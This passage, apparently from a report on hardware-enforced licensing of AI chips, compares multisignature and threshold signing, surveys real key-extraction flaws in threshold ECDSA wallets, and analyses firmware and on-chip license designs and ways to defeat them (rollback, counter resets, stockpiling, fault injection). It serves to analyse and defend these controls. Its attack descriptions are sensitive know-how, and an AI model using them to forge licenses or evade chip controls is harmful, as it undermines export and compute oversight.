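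The loop counts a signer only after finding a valid signature under that signer's name, so an earlier bad signature under A's name can't block A's real one. But the loop compares names, not keys, so if the stored list held one public key under two names, its owner would count twice. Whoever writes the list has to check for duplicate keys.

Because k is only a number in the code, different decisions can easily have different quorums. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a permitted range. A license scheme could likewise require three of five signatures for a routine renewal and four of five to change the keyholders.

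Anyone who has the license can also prove who approved it, since it carries their signatures. Proving that a keyholder did not sign something is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the keyholder's private key.

Replacing a keyholder means changing the list inside every chip. An update can do this, and it needs a quorum's approval like any other update. A dismissed keyholder's signature still counts on any chip that never installs the update. Petrie and Aarne propose that each license specify a minimum software version, so that an outdated chip stops when its current license runs out.

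Counting signatures takes very little hardware. In *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority*, Tolkachev presented open-source startup code that counts ECDSA signatures on an STM32F4, a general-purpose microcontroller. In the discussion, Tolkachev agreed that firmware signed by two maintainers could overwrite the stored keys on this chip if it had enough privileges. Similarly, on an AI chip, an attacker who can change the stored k from three to one needs only one keyholder, and an attacker who can replace the stored public keys needs none.

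### Threshold signature: the chip sees one signer

With a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key, checks one signature and needs no counting logic. A quorum could therefore issue licenses for a chip designed for a single issuer, such as the one in CNAS's operating license, without any change to the chip. Replacing a keyholder is also easier, because the others can refresh their shares without that keyholder and the public key stays the same.

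But the chip can't enforce m. In the small example from the last section, the private key was 5 and the public key was 5·G. The public key would be the same if any two keyholders could sign, or if one official had the whole key on a laptop. "Three of five" describes how the keyholders made and stored their shares, which nobody can confirm by examining the chip or the license. The keyholders have better evidence because they took part in creating the key.

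Even the keyholders can be wrong about m. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) disclosed a flaw in key-generation software for several protocols, including FROST, that let one malicious participant secretly raise the number of shares needed to sign. In a 3-of-5 scheme, if the number were raised to four, three keyholders would produce a signature that every chip rejects. If it were raised to six, all five together could not license anything.

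A threshold signature doesn't show which keyholders signed. The Ethereum Foundation's guidance for institutions that hold digital assets with threshold signatures relies on a separate audit log to record who took part. For chip licenses, the keyholders or their coordinator would keep that log, and an inspector with only the license could not check it. A government angry about a license can't tell from the signature which keyholders to punish, but the same anonymity protects keyholders who colluded.

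If some decisions need a larger quorum, the keyholders have to create another shared key for those decisions, and the chip has to store the matching public key too.

### Reconstructed key: one device has the quorum's power

The chip cannot distinguish a signature made with a reconstructed key from a threshold signature, but reconstruction requires the keyholders to trust the device that assembles the key. While that device has the whole key, it can sign anything, including licenses it never displayed. As with Shamir's check-signing device, someone who had tampered with it could also keep a copy of the key and sign alone.

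Refreshing the shares would not undo the theft of an assembled key. If the keyholders noticed the theft, they would have to put a new key into every chip. Letting the AI chip assemble the key would be even worse, because every chip would then briefly contain the whole key, and a smuggler could take as long as needed to pull one apart.

The method's main advantage is that it works with any signature algorithm, including some that nobody knows how to split efficiently.

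| For a three-of-five license | Multisignature | Threshold signature | Reconstructed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | Five public keys and the number three | One public key | One public key |
| What the chip verifies | Signatures from three different listed keyholders | One signature | One signature |
| Evidence of who signed | The license itself | The keyholders' own logs | The keyholders' own logs |
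| What a thief must steal | Three private keys | Three shares from the same period | Three shares, or the whole key from the assembling device |
| How to replace a keyholder | Update the list in every chip | Refresh the shares | Refresh the shares, if no copy of the key has leaked |
| A larger quorum for some decisions | Store another number | Create another shared key | Create another shared key |

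The choice between the first two methods depends on where the keyholders want the three-of-five rule enforced. A multisignature puts the rule in the chip, where every party can inspect it but a thief can also attack it. A threshold signature leaves it to the keyholders and their software. Rival governments would probably prefer to see the rule in the chip. The table also assumes that a thief needs three shares to obtain a threshold key, but threshold-signing software has repeatedly failed to guarantee this.

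### Flaws in threshold-signing software

The best evidence comes from cryptocurrency wallets, which use threshold ECDSA to guard large sums and so attract capable attackers. Two sets of flaws made public in August 2023 each let a single dishonest signer recover the private key, so a nominal three-of-five or twelve-of-eighteen quorum was in practice one-of-n.

In three attacks it named TSSHOCK, the security firm Verichains extracted whole keys from several popular programs after one or two signatures. The signing process finished normally, so the other signers saw nothing wrong. Some of the underlying mistakes were small. One library joined values ambiguously before hashing them, so different inputs could give the same hash. An auditor had reported this in 2019 and rated it low severity, but the later fix did not remove the cause. Another project had cut the repetitions in a security proof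 from 128 to one to save time, which gave a cheater a 50% chance of passing by guessing.

Verichains named nine affected projects. BNB Chain, Taurus and THORChain had fixed their code by the time Verichains published its results. Axelar, ING Bank and Swingby had not, and ZenGo no longer maintained its library. Axelar's code was affected despite having gone through three audits in 2021.

The other set is known as BitForge. Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024), in *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, described four attacks, including one on a protocol of the custody company BitGo. One attack needed about a million signatures, and the others needed 256, 16 and one. The team tested two of the attacks on its own accounts at ZenGo and BitGo and recovered the companies' shares of the keys. According to *Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading Wallets* (2023), the slides from a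 talk on this work, 16 vendors and software libraries were affected.

BitGo's protocol omitted the zero-knowledge proofs, and the company soon retired it. Adding a proof that each signer's encryption key is well formed fixed the most widely used protocols. The 256-signature attack worked against every implementation of Lindell's two-party protocol that the team examined. Lindell's instructions were to stop signing after one invalid signature, which would have prevented the attack, but Makriyannis and colleagues called this somewhat unrealistic. A program can't easily distinguish an attack from an ordinary bug, and the rule lets one hostile signer stop all signing.

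In November 2025, the wallet company DFNS disclosed two more flaws, both in CGGMP21, the 2021 version of the CGGMP protocol. In *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained*, Varlakov (2025) explains that the published protocol paper left out a check that its own security proof assumed. DFNS had followed the paper, so its software lacked the check too, and one malicious signer could have recovered the full key. The company released a patch, and a newer version of its library adds further checks in case the proof contains other unstated assumptions.

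The second flaw affects keyholders who do the slow part of signing in advance and then see only the hash of each message. An attacker can ask them to sign a specially chosen hash and turn the result into a valid signature on a different message. Fixing this would require a different protocol, so the new library blocks the combination of advance work and hash-only signing. Keyholders therefore have another reason to insist on seeing the complete license.

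In May 2026, an attacker used flaws of this kind to steal about $10.7 million from THORChain, a cryptocurrency exchange network whose members jointly hold the keys to its vaults. The attacker joined as an ordinary member and emptied one of the five vaults two days later. Signing normally requires 12 of the 18 members in a group, but the attacker had worked out the whole key alone. According to THORChain, the forged signature was indistinguishable from a proper one, so it did not trigger the automatic safeguards.

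The theft combined three weaknesses that each looked minor. The developers of the original library had fixed all three by 2024, but THORChain was running an older copy. Its team had checked the code against BitForge and TSSHOCK in late 2025 and concluded that neither attack applied. The warning sign was 864 failed signing attempts caused by one member in two and a half days, but nobody was counting failures by member. THORChain has since patched the software and plans to replace the protocol with a simpler one. Peterson (2026) reported in *One bad node* that others were running the same cryptography.

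A license scheme would be less likely than THORChain to have a hostile member, because it would choose its keyholders while THORChain admits anyone who puts up enough money. But a quorum exists because one keyholder might be hostile. A license thief would also be harder to catch. The THORChain theft came to light within minutes because money was moving. Someone with a stolen license key could load forged licenses into smuggled chips with no network connection, and every chip would work as if three keyholders had approved.

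All of these key thefts involved ECDSA, and most exploited the Paillier encryption that many threshold ECDSA protocols need. The THORChain attack did not expose vaults that used a Schnorr-type scheme, and the FROST flaw that Trail of Bits found could block signing but did not reveal the key. The record is therefore a stronger reason to avoid threshold ECDSA than to avoid threshold signatures in general. A multisignature avoids the problem more completely, because the keyholders never exchange messages that depend on their secrets, and a bug in one keyholder's software exposes only that keyholder's key. If all five keyholders use the same faulty software, though, an attacker may be able to steal each key the same way.

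### Which algorithm to build into the chip

A chipmaker may build the license-checking key and algorithm into the circuits so that no attacker can change them. Both then have to last as long as the chip. ECDSA and Schnorr signatures are compact and familiar, but they are vulnerable to quantum computers, so Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant signatures. They added that AI might speed up progress in quantum computing.

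BLS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, are the easiest to split. The signer hashes the license to a point H on an elliptic curve, and the signature is x·H, where x is the private key. There is no nonce. In the small example, keyholders 1 and 3 have shares 8 and 14 and weights 10 and 8, so each publishes its share times H, and anyone can compute

10 · (8·H) + 8 · (14·H) = 192·H = 5·H

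because 192 leaves a remainder of 5 modulo 17. The keyholders send one message each and never need to talk to one another. However, the chip has to perform a more complicated calculation, called a pairing, to check the result, and BLS is no safer than ECDSA against a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not standardized it.

Hash-based signatures depend only on hash functions, which the other schemes also need. In the basic version, the signer publishes hashes of many secret numbers and later signs a message by revealing some of them. Each set of secrets is a one-time key, because signing a second message reveals more numbers, which a forger may be able to combine. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the two kinds that NIST has approved. In stateful schemes, the signer must record which one-time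 keys it has used, and a mistake can make forgery possible. SLH-DSA, the stateless kind, needs no such record.

Hash functions scramble their input, so keyholders can't combine partial signatures with Shamir's weighted sums as they can with Schnorr signatures. Brandão and Peralta do not expect anyone to find an efficient general way to split these keys. Designers who want hash-based signatures for licenses could use a multisignature, where each keyholder has an ordinary key, or accept the risks of reconstructing a split key.

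ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, looks more promising because its signing equation resembles Schnorr's:

z = y + c·s

An ML-DSA signature includes z = y + c·s, where s is the private key, y is a random mask and c is the challenge. The numbers in s have to be small, and a finished signature must not reveal anything about them. Suppose the mask is a whole number from −10 to 10 and c·s is between −2 and 2. If z were 12, anyone could conclude that the mask was 10 and c·s was 2. The signer therefore discards any z outside the range −8 to 8 and tries again with a new mask. Within that range, every value of z is equally likely whatever c·s is, so z reveals nothing about c·s. Real ML-DSA applies several such tests, and signing takes about four or five attempts on average.

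A single signer can run the tests privately, but several keyholders have to find out whether a candidate passes without anyone seeing the ones that fail, which takes extra rounds of communication. Shamir's weights cause a separate problem. In the small example they were 10 and 8, which are large modulo 17, and ML-DSA relies on small secrets, which become large when multiplied by such weights. One way around this is to hide everything under much more random noise, but *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) notes that the signatures then grow to about 17 kilobytes, five times the standard size. A chip with a standard ML-DSA checker would reject them.

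Newer designs produce standard signatures. One of them, *TALUS* (2026), moves the hardest test to a preparation stage before the message arrives. At the middle security level, about 32% of random masks pass, so the keyholders need roughly three tries to find a usable one.

NIST is collecting such designs through its threshold call, which invites methods for splitting keys. Researchers submitted 60 write-ups over three rounds of previews in 2026. Three cover threshold ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS), and two of those teams reported patents or pending patents that may apply. Two more describe threshold hash-based signatures, despite the low expectations. After the last talks in October, NIST had still not set a deadline for full submissions. It has promised public analysis and a report rather than a standard.

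A chip designer does not have to wait for this. The call requires that a threshold ML-DSA signature pass the ordinary ML-DSA check, so a chip with a standard checker could accept one later. Until then, the chip could count three ordinary ML-DSA signatures, which total about 10 kilobytes, a trivial amount for a monthly license. If the keyholders later trust a threshold scheme, the FlexHEG loop lets them approve an update that reduces the list to one shared key and sets k to one.

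### The risk of a fixed algorithm

Confidence in an algorithm can change quickly. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

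A chipmaker that had built ECDSA into its license circuits could not tell from this announcement whether its licenses were still hard to forge, and it could not switch algorithms as a company can on its own servers. Counting several signatures wouldn't help, because a method that recovers one private key from its public key would also recover the other four.

Newer algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. HAWK is not yet in use, but it was one of nine candidates that NIST advanced to the third round of its search for additional signature standards.

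Putting the algorithm in firmware makes it replaceable, but then whoever can sign new firmware can also remove the license check. Conversely, Petrie and Aarne warn that if no update can change the rules, nobody can patch a security flaw in them without the users' cooperation. A chip could avoid relying on one algorithm by requiring each keyholder to sign every license twice, once with ML-DSA and once with a hash-based scheme, and counting the keyholder only if both signatures are valid. The chip would then make six checks per license instead of three, and an attacker would have to break both algorithms. THORChain is exploring a similar arrangement for its vaults, in which two keys that use different cryptography must both sign.

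## Design on paper: expiring licenses enforced by firmware

Firmware is the quickest place to put a license check because a chipmaker can update it on chips that customers already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes about the simplest version that could work, with a small license file and a few rules that the firmware applies when the chip starts and while it runs. The argument rests on security features that Nvidia lists for its H100, and Petrie had no prototype to test or attack.

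### The license and the countdown

A license has four parts.

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Chip identity | Ties the license to one chip |
| License number | Lets the chip reject a license it has already used |
| Allowance | Says how many clock cycles the chip may run |
| Signature | Proves that the regulator approved the other three parts |

A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose it over a count of arithmetic operations because it comes closest to running time, which is easy to write rules about. Every AI chip can count cycles, and most of them probably have several clocks that the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

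The example license in the design allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running continuously at 2 GHz would use up in a little under six days. At that rate, each chip would need about 63 licenses a year, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would need more than six million. No keyholder could review each license, so people would have to decide which owners and data centers qualify and leave the individual signatures to software.

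The chip handles a license as follows.

1. At startup, secure boot confirms that the chipmaker signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a license in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. The chip identity must match, the license number must be higher than any the chip has used, the allowance must be sensible (a negative one could confuse the counter), and the signature must fit the regulator's public key.
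3. If no license passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the firmware records its number permanently and then adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The firmware has to record the number before the chip starts work. If it waited until the allowance ran out, an owner could run the chip for five days, cut the power and load the same license again.

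The counter is lost when the chip loses power. An owner whose chip restarts on the second day loses about four days of allowance. Petrie accepted this because saving the counter would require memory that the firmware can rewrite and an attacker can't.

### Reuse, copying and old firmware

Because license numbers only go up, the chip needs to remember only the highest one it has used. If it keeps that number in ordinary flash memory, an attacker can reuse licenses. Suppose the highest number used is 7. The attacker copies the memory, uses up license 8 and writes the old contents back, and the chip accepts license 8 again. Having the chip sign its record doesn't help, since the restored record carries a genuine signature.

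Petrie proposes keeping the number in eFuses, on-chip fuses that firmware can burn and nobody can restore. A chip might have an estimated tens or hundreds of unused bits, and in the simplest kind of counter each license burns one. With 100 fuses and six-day licenses, the chip would run out after 19 months. To last five years, each license would have to cover about 18 days, so a refusal would take longer to take effect. Restarts also use up fuses, because each one discards the current license. A chip that restarted every week would exhaust 100 fuses in under two years, however much use each license allowed.

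The other option is for the chip to request approval each time it starts. A fresh license nonce then replaces the permanent record, but somebody has to answer every request. If a power failure restarts 10,000 chips at night, they all sit idle until their licenses arrive. Petrie suggests that the regulator immediately sign licenses for chips it has approved in advance. Under a three-of-five rule, this would require at least three keyholders to run automatic signing servers that are always online, and an attacker who broke into three of them would get licenses without any person's approval.

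The chip identity stops an owner from using one license on thousands of chips, as long as nobody can change the identity. A chip that left the factory without one could generate a random identity and store it in secure memory.

Old firmware is a threat because it carries the chipmaker's valid signature but contains no license check. Rollback protection addresses this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. The factory would set this minimum on new chips. Owners of existing chips would have to raise it themselves and prove it through device attestation, in which the chip signs a report of its own state with a built-in private key.

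If version 6 has a bug in the license check and version 7 fixes it, a chip whose minimum version is 5 can still load version 6. Rohlf (2024), an early critic of the idea, pointed out that such an attack would be cheap because one bug that lets an attacker run their own code works on every chip with the same firmware, whereas extracting a different secret from each chip costs money each time. Rohlf also expected a state to obtain the firmware and search it for bugs.

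Someone with physical access to the chip could also, for example, disturb its voltage to make secure boot fail, or interfere with the wires that feed the cycle counter. Petrie proposed comparing several meters and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagreed, and thought that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The design doesn't specify exactly how the chip halts, so it is unclear how an attacker might prevent it.

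### How long a refusal takes to work

Nobody can revoke a license, so a refusal to renew takes effect only when the chip has used everything the keyholders already signed:

longest delay = (unused allowance + allowances in saved licenses) ÷ clock speed

A chip that has just loaded one 10¹⁵-cycle license and has three more in storage can run for another 23 days. Honest operators need some licenses in reserve because thousands of chips work in step during a large training run, and one that halts can stall the rest. But a refusal to issue new licenses might not affect a group that needed its cluster for only two weeks to seize power.

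The 23 days count only the time the chip is running. The license contains no date, and the chip has no trusted way to tell the date, so an unused license never expires. An owner who expected to be cut off could collect licenses, leave the chips switched off and use the licenses years later.

To prevent stockpiling, Petrie would have regulators ask for attested proof of use before they issue more licenses. If a chip has received licenses 1 to 12 and its signed report gives 9 as the highest number used, three are outstanding, and the regulator can wait until the chip uses some of them before issuing more. This lets the regulator limit how long a chip can keep running on unused licenses. Having the chip make a new license request at each startup also limits stockpiling, because a license that answers one request is useless once the chip loses power.

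The proof is reliable only if the chip's private key stays secret. In discussing location checks, O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who can read this key can load it onto another chip and have that chip respond instead. An owner could forge reports of license use the same way. Keyholders also need the matching public keys to check the reports, and in Petrie's design the chipmaker keeps the list of these keys. Unless each keyholder has its own copy, they all depend on the chipmaker to know which reports are genuine.

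Keyholders would also have to pool their records. Under a two-of-five rule, an owner could collect three licenses from keyholders A and B and three more from C and D, and neither pair would know about the other's licenses. Under a three-of-five rule, any two groups of three share at least one member, who could notice the extra licenses.

### A quorum for licenses and a single key for firmware

Petrie worried that the regulator's private key might leak, since anyone with it could issue licenses. One suggested protection was to require signatures on each license from several regulators, or from some fraction of an approved group, such as two thirds. With six regulators, two thirds means four must sign and any three can block. Petrie did not pick a number or a signing method, and noted that the choice depends on which organizations regulate AI chips. Chipmakers could deliver the signed licenses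 but probably should not help decide who gets them, because they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal.

But whoever can sign firmware can get around any such quorum, and in this design the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which only the chipmaker's signature protects. The collusion threshold is therefore the number of keyholders needed to issue a license or the number of people needed to sign firmware, whichever is smaller. If four of six regulators must approve a license but one employee of the chipmaker can sign firmware, the threshold is one.

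Petrie recognized the danger, mentioning both theft of the key and an employee who plants a back door, but recommended only that the chipmaker keep the key secure. That would not stop a government from ordering the company to sign firmware. The license quorum is therefore meaningful only if signing firmware also requires a quorum.

This is fairly simple for new chips. The startup code that the chipmaker builds into the circuits could require firmware to carry signatures from the keyholders as well as the chipmaker, much as FlexHEG would require k of n parties to approve an update. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for a built-in cap on total computation, with a governing body overseeing the authorization of firmware updates.

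Requiring approval from several parties is harder on existing chips. If their startup code checks only the chipmaker's signature, licensing firmware can't add a second requirement, because the startup code runs first and will load any newer firmware the chipmaker has signed. The alternative is to split the chipmaker's key among several keyholders, whose threshold signatures the chips would accept without any change. But the chipmaker has held the whole key for years and can't prove that it has destroyed every copy.

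A firmware quorum also has to approve security patches, and a keyholder that delays one leaves every chip exposed in the meantime. The quorum is also of little use if the keyholders sign whatever file the chipmaker sends. To check the file, they would need the source code, people able to read it, and a way to confirm that the file was built from that code.

### Slowing the chip down instead

RAND's version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance instead of halting it. A single chip at that speed would be nearly useless. But if the slowed chips could still communicate well enough to be used together, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case would do the work of 24, and a million would do the work of 10,000.

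In the slow mode, an operator whose license lapses because of a clerical error can still save work in progress and run diagnostics. Keyholders can also refuse a license more easily, because a mistaken refusal does less harm. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip could slow only one function, such as memory transfers. With either version, the delay before a refusal takes effect is the same, because the chip must first use up its allowance.

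Intel On Demand, the commercial precedent RAND cites, is closer to the slow mode than to the halt, because a customer without a license still has a working processor. It is weak evidence of whether data-center customers would accept a chip that stops altogether when someone else declines to sign a license.

### The 2024 timetable and what happened next

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months. In the best case, both new chips and those already sold could have licensing within 12 months, and a stronger hardware version would follow in two to four years. Petrie called the development estimate rough because the necessary chip details aren't public. One unknown is how much secure memory the H100 has left for recording licenses.

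Licensing firmware had not arrived by the end of spring 2025, and Congress has since concentrated on finding diverted chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether they have been diverted within a year of enactment, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Stronger mechanisms are optional and might take about four years. According to CSIS, an earlier draft prohibited features that disable a chip without due process and postponed any slowing of chips until after a feasibility study.

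Industry has resisted even tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense package. If the Act passes in that package, exported chips will have to be traceable but will still run without a license.

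### Chips that would never need a license

A firmware design could in principle reach chips already in use, but only if their owners install the update. Petrie suggested requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of a warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. These measures would not persuade smugglers, who have no warranty and have good reason to keep the old firmware.

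The number of such chips may be large. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which can be traced to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, which is their rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster.

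Those chips are harder to find at smaller sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually pick out. A facility with 1,000 needs cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. Even 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations, the ceiling in Al Ramiah and colleagues' Pause Button, in about five weeks if each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves a third of that.

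Rohlf concluded that the mechanism offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because an adversary will use the chips that lack it. That conclusion goes too far for smuggling, where a license that makes each new shipment less valuable is worth having even if older chips escape it. It is closer to true for a global pause, which one large hidden cluster could defeat. Older chips fall behind newer ones, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model requires, so unlicensed chips could remain useful for years.

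## Design on paper: thousands of license checks built into the chip

The firmware design checks each license in one place, so an attacker who gets past that check controls the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed building thousands of copies of the check into the circuits of new chips. Each copy, called a security block, produces its own license nonce, checks its own license and controls a small piece of logic that the chip can't work without. The main aim is to stop a secret, non-government project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious aim is to stop a government that possesses the chips.

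### One block through a cycle

A block has five parts: a random number generator, a public key, a signature checker, a counter for the allowance, and the piece of essential logic. Petrie's simplest example of essential logic is a switch that sends data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. On a chip with 1,000 blocks, one of them would go through this cycle:

1. The chip powers on. The block's allowance is zero, so its switch passes no data.
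2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, its license nonce.
3. A small processor elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all 1,000 blocks and sends them out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licenses.
4. The issuer signs each nonce it approves, and the same processor passes each license back to the right block.
5. The block checks that the license fits its current nonce and that the signature fits its public key. If so, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
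6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the switch stops until another license arrives.

The processor that carries the messages can lose or garble them, but it can't make a valid signature, so the design treats it as untrusted. The public key is part of the circuit's physical pattern, so nobody can change the key after manufacture.

Fresh nonces keep an owner from reusing or stockpiling licenses, as in the firmware version that requests approval at each startup. But every restart then requires new licenses for every block.

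### Checking the numbers

An old license would work on any block that produced the same nonce. Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licenses a day for five years. Petrie gives the total as 36 trillion licenses, but those figures multiply to 3.65 trillion, which makes the chance about 10⁻²⁶. The mistake is harmless, because even if ten billion blocks each drew a new nonce every hour for five years, the chance of any match would be below one in a billion.

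The estimate of the blocks' size matters more. Petrie allows about 9,000 logic gates for each signature checker, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The 9,000-gate figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes a processor for the main elliptic-curve calculation on 163-bit numbers. Modern systems generally use about 256 bits, and checking a signature takes more than that one calculation. *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) describes designs that use 15,747 to 16,618 gates for a complete ECDSA check at 191 or 192 bits. Ten thousand blocks of that size would take about 0.8% of an H100's transistors.

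The 256-bit circuit that Pirotte, Vliegen and colleagues describe in *Design of a fully balanced ASIC coprocessor implementing complete addition formulas* uses 66,510 gates for the main calculation alone. At that size, 10,000 blocks would take up 3.3% of the chip. The circuit handles whole 256-bit numbers at once, so a slower one that worked on 16 bits at a time would probably be smaller. On any of these figures, the share stays well below 1% with 1,000 blocks, but it might not with 10,000 blocks at current key sizes.

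An m-of-n rule adds little to the size of a block. Wenger and Hutter's 192-bit design checks a signature in about 1.4 million clock cycles, or 1.4 milliseconds at 1 GHz. To enforce a 3-of-5 rule, a block could check three signatures in turn with the same circuit. It would need extra space only for four more public keys and a record of which keyholders have signed.

### What the keyholders would be approving

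Petrie does not cover how to decide whether to authorize a chip, but mentions domestic regulators or countries in an international agreement as possible authorizing parties. The threat analysis includes a quorum only as a defense against theft of the signing key. Petrie leaves to future work the use of a quorum as a governance rule, under which several parties must approve a license.

The fixed public key makes it harder to choose between a multisignature and a threshold signature. With a multisignature, nobody can replace a keyholder on existing chips. If three of five keyholders permanently lost their keys, every chip would stop for good when its current allowance ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. A threshold signature would still let the keyholders replace a member, but the chips could not enforce the quorum.

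A random nonce also doesn't show which chip produced it. An owner with 1,000 registered chips could switch off 100 of them and submit nonces from 100 smuggled chips instead. The keyholders would receive the expected number of nonces and have no reason to refuse to sign. To prevent this, the license could name a chip, and each block could compare that name with an identity in its own permanent memory.

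### Two billion approvals a day

Petrie uses the figures of 1,000 blocks, a million chips and two licenses a day only to estimate how often nonces repeat. They also imply a load on the keyholders that the paper does not calculate:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second

Under a three-of-five rule, three keyholders must each approve every license, for a total of about 69,000 approvals a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the total rises to about 690,000 a second.

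A keyholder signing with its own key could manage this, because an ordinary server can make tens of thousands of elliptic-curve signatures a second. Threshold ECDSA would be much harder, because three signers need 12 encrypted conversions per signature, or about 280,000 a second for even the smaller load. Either way, the signing would have to be automatic.

Licenses that lasted three days instead of half a day would reduce the load to a sixth, but a chip could then run for up to three days after the keyholders decided to cut it off.

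### Signing in batches

The keyholders could instead sign many nonces at once by using a hash tree. If four blocks have nonces A, B, C and D, the owner's software hashes each nonce, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair results together to get a single number called the root. The keyholders sign only the root. Block A receives the signed root, the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D. It hashes its own nonce, combines the result with the two hashes in turn, and checks that it arrives at the root. Nobody can add a fifth nonce afterwards, because that would change the root.

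The number of hashes each block needs grows slowly. A tree of 1,000 nonces takes ten, and a tree of a billion takes 30.

Internet engineers already have detailed designs for this. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies a protocol in which computers ask a server for the time and include a random nonce in each request. The server puts the requests in a hash tree and answers them all with one signature. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for the certificates that identify websites. Several independent parties sign the same tree, which makes the design close to a multisignature license.

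With one tree per chip, each keyholder would sign 2 million roots a day, or 23 a second instead of 23,000. With one tree an hour for all the chips, each keyholder would sign 24 times a day, and checking a block's place in the tree would take 27 hashes.

The addition to each block also looks small. A block that checks signatures already has to compute hashes, so it needs only some extra memory and instructions. In Wenger and Hutter's design, each 16-bit word of working memory takes about 24 gates and each stored instruction about five. Storing two 32-byte hashes and 100 more instructions would therefore add about 1,250 gates, or 8% of the block. Across 10,000 blocks, that is about 0.06% of an H100. These are rough estimates from a 2011 design, but they would have to be off by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion.

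Batching solves the signing problem, but it can hide what the keyholders are signing. To check a tree, each keyholder needs the full list of nonces, which is 32 gigabytes a day for a million chips. Seeing only the root is no better than seeing only the hash of a license. Using one tree per chip would fix this if the keyholders signed the chip's identity along with the root and the blocks checked it. A root signed for one registered chip would then not work on any other.

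This version would also help with an objection Petrie mentions. Owners of data centers with no outside connection may worry that the outgoing nonces conceal stolen data. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip. But 1,000 nonces of 16 bytes each take up 16 kilobytes, and 10,000 take up 160 kilobytes. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would send out 16 gigabytes of random-looking numbers at every renewal. If the data center built the trees itself and sent only a 32-byte root for each chip, the total would be 3.2 megabytes.

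### How much the redundancy is worth

Petrie argues that this design favors the defender, because an attacker must defeat the blocks one after another without breaking the chip, whereas in computer security an attacker usually needs to succeed only once. Fault injection is unreliable even against one circuit, and the attacker would have to use it against thousands. An ion beam can rewire a circuit, but the parts of a modern AI chip are smaller than most such tools can resolve. Petrie would also place the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a slip ruins the chip. An attacker with $1 billion to spend on 10,000 chips would have $100,000 per chip, or $100 per block if each chip had 1,000 blocks.

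The paper is inconsistent about how many blocks the attacker must defeat. The requirement is "every single" one in the introduction but a majority in the description of the design. If an attack works on each block with a probability of 90%, the attacker has about a 10⁻⁴⁶ chance of defeating all 1,000 but is almost certain to defeat more than half.

Which figure applies depends on what the blocks control. Chipmakers already sell AI chips with some faulty cores switched off, so an attacker might manage without the cores whose blocks stay locked. But the chip can't work without a switch that all the data must pass through. Petrie says that several blocks should guard every path and that an audit of the layout should confirm this, but the paper doesn't include a layout.

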